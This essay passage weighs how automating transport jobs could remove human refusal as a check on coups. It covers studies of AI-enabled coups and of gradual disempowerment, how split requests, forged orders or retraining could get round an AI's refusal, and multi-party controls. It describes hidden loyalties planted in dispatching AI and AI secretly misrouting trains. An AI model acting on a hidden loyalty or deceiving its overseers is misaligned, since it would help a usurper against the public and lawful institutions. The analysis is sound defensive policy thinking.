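Some repairs now depend on the manufacturer. When several Polish trains would not start after servicing in an independent workshop, the workshop hired the hacking group Dragon Sector. In 2023 the group reported finding code that locked a train if it had spent time at certain rival workshops. The manufacturer, Newag, denied adding the code. Whoever wrote it could immobilise a train without going near it, and the drivers and maintainers did not know why the trains would not start.

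### Which jobs will go first

The table ranks the jobs by how soon machines could do at least half of the work in the United States. The worker numbers are approximate.

| Job | Workers | What runs without them in late 2026 | Main obstacle | Who can still stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Taxi driving | Over 1 million, many part-time | Over half a million rides a week | Unusual situations, regulators' trust | The company, regulators, remote staff |
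| 2. Long-haul lorry driving | 2 million | A few dozen lorries, perhaps up to 200 | Proof of safety, cost, state law | Depot staff, mechanics, the software company |
| 3. Container-port work | 70,000 | Yard work at a few terminals | Contracts, cost of conversion | Lashers, crane staff, technicians |
| 4. Main-line train driving | 50,000 | Almost nothing | Crew rule, old equipment, open track | Signallers, maintainers, recovery drivers |
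| 5. Maintenance and recovery | 45,000 on railways | Some inspection | Variety of physical work | The maintainers themselves |

Driverless taxis come first because a company can add them one at a time to existing roads, and a breakdown blocks a lane rather than a whole railway line. Lorries have similar advantages and follow a few years later. A port operator has to rebuild a terminal, and on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts it must also wait until 2030 or reach a deal with dockworkers sooner. Railways have to equip thousands of locomotives, which may last thirty years or more, to work with a single system before they can remove the last drivers.

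Half of taxi rides in the largest cities could plausibly be driverless by the early 2030s, and half of main-line trains perhaps not before the 2040s, though these are guesses. Better AI could shorten the software work considerably, but it would do less to speed up buying locomotives or building terminals. Maintenance is the hardest to predict because it depends on whether somebody builds a cheap, dexterous robot that can work in the rain.

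A usurper would want these jobs automated in almost the reverse order. Driverless taxis would be nearly useless for taking a capital, but machines that could drive any train and repair any set of points would replace drivers and repair crews, the two groups whose refusal is hardest to get around. Machines therefore seem likely to take the jobs that best protect a country against a coup among the last.

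### Can AI replace a usurper's helpers?

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) make the general version of this argument in *AI-Enabled Coups*. People who seize power have always needed others to fight, administer and keep services running, and those others can refuse. Advanced AI could do this work instead. If it obeys a few leaders, they need the cooperation of far fewer people. The paper concludes that a small group, or even one person, could take over a country even if nearly all its citizens objected.

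They identify three main sources of danger. Leaders could openly build AI systems that are loyal to them personally rather than to the law or an institution. Somebody could hide such a loyalty in a system that appears to serve everyone, and it might spread into the army and the government before anyone noticed. A small group could also get exclusive access to much more capable AI than anybody else has, and use it to plan and to develop weapons. In transport, hidden loyalty is perhaps the most worrying of these, because dispatching software that secretly gave priority to one commander's trains would look normal until the coup.

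The transport cases give some reason to doubt the second step, that AI can do the work, because AI has to replace every group that can stop the system. So far, automation in Paris and at Rio Tinto has mainly replaced drivers, and the remaining groups can still refuse to work.

But the danger may arrive well before full automation, once the remaining groups of workers are small enough for a usurper to replace, bribe or threaten.

 

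Opponents of a coup would also have AI, which could spot suspicious troop movements, warn thousands of workers within seconds and help them check which orders were lawful, as the telegraph did for the railwaymen of 1917. This helps only if the two sides have systems of similar quality, which is why Davidson and colleagues worry so much about exclusive access.

Human refusal also never reliably prevented coups. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 coup attempts between 1950 and 2010, and about half of them succeeded. Most soldiers and officials in those countries presumably obeyed or waited to see who would win. AI could therefore remove only a partial safeguard, but even a partial safeguard matters a good deal if it helps some coups fail.

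### Losing influence without a coup

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes a slower danger that needs no usurper. Governments and companies serve people partly because voters and customers tell them to, and partly because they cannot function without people's work, taxes and obedience. As AI takes over more of the work, institutions lose the second reason. People's formal rights may then weaken too, because institutions that no longer depend on people risk less by ignoring them. Competition makes it hard for any company or country to hold back from using AI. Changes in the economy, politics and culture could reinforce one another until people had lost most of their influence, without anyone planning it.

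Bargaining in transport suggests that workers have more leverage when employers need them. BHP's drivers and the ILA won large pay rises because ore and containers could not move without them, while American telegraphers could not save their jobs once railways had other ways to direct trains. But former telegraphers could still vote, so these cases don't show that a group also loses its political rights when employers stop needing it.

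Pensioners are a counterexample. They do little paid work, yet governments in rich democracies treat them generously, because they vote and because younger people expect to grow old. Norway also stayed democratic after oil money made its government less dependent on taxing wages. But Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, and pensioners live among working relatives whom the state still needs. We can't infer from either case what would happen if a government needed hardly anybody. The argument is more convincing as a warning about long-term pressure than as a forecast.

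Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how much influence people still have, keeping human decisions in important institutions, taxing the income that AI generates, and giving citizens faster ways to influence government. The dockworkers' example suggests acting early, because a group can get lasting guarantees while others still need its work and may find nobody willing to negotiate afterwards.

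### AI that refuses unlawful orders

If human refusal has been a safeguard, developers could train AI systems to refuse too. Davidson and colleagues want developers to adopt explicit rules against helping with coups and to test their systems for hidden loyalties. In the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic similarly notes that illegitimate seizures of power have traditionally needed "many hands", and asks Claude to refuse to be one of them, even if the request comes from Anthropic.

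Copies of one AI model would tend to obey or refuse an order together, while human drivers can decide separately. Suppose 40 troop trains each have a human driver who obeys an unlawful order with probability 0.9, independently of the others. On average 36 trains run, but the chance that all 40 run is only about 1.5%. If copies of one model drive all the trains, and there is a 90% chance that its training leaves it willing to obey, the average is still 36, but the chance that all 40 run rises to 90%, and otherwise none run. Good training could make refusal far more likely than it is among people, but a failure in that training would affect every train.

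The system would also have to recognise the order as unlawful. A dispatching program instructed to give priority to trains 1 to 40 gets no information about who is on board. A usurper could split a plan into many harmless-looking requests, forge a message from the president, or describe the operation as an exercise. Russian stationmasters had a similar problem when two leaders sent them contradictory telegrams, but they could ask the soldiers on the platform where they were going. An AI system would need some equivalent, such as access to court rulings and parliamentary votes through channels that the person giving the orders does not control.

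The opposite mistake could also be serious. A system that wrongly identified a lawful government's actions as a coup might hold up troops on their way to a flood or an invasion. Training it to refuse openly and tell several responsible people why would be safer than letting it misroute trains in secret, as Kornilov's opponents did. Open refusal gives people a chance to correct an error and lets them take over by hand.

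None of this helps if the usurper can change or replace the model. With access to its internal parameters and enough skilled staff, they could retrain it to obey. They could also switch to an older model or an ordinary optimisation program, which cannot refuse. Protecting the model against tampering therefore matters as much as training it well.

### Splitting control among several parties

Davidson and colleagues also recommend that no single person or company control the most powerful AI systems, and that armies buy AI from several suppliers. Similarly, a railway could require two or three organisations to approve any change to its dispatching software or to the priority of military trains. These could be the railway itself, the regulator and an independent body in a different city.

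Requiring more approvals makes a usurper less likely to succeed, but it also makes a legitimate change more likely to be blocked. Suppose each of three organisations would give in to a usurper with probability 0.3 and would wrongly block a legitimate change with probability 0.05.

| Approvals required | Chance that the usurper gets them | Chance of wrongly blocking a legitimate change |
|---|---|---|
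| One particular organisation | 30% | 5% |
| Any two of the three | 22% | 0.7% |
| All three | 2.7% | 14% |

Requiring any two makes mistakes rare but adds little protection. Requiring all three adds much more protection but blocks one legitimate change in seven. The figures also assume that the organisations decide independently. If soldiers could reach all three offices on the same morning, or if all three used the same software to check requests, the real protection would be much weaker.

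Several parties could also hold the power to switch vehicles off. CNN reported that in 2022 Russian soldiers took farm machinery worth nearly $5 million from a dealer in occupied Melitopol and shipped some of it to Chechnya, where it would not start because somebody had locked it remotely. Driverless lorries and locomotives could be made to need fresh permission every day, so a usurper who captured a depot could run its vehicles only until midnight. But a lawful government would depend on the same permissions, and a fault in the system that sent them could stop a country's freight as suddenly as the network fault of 13 November 2026 stopped its flights.
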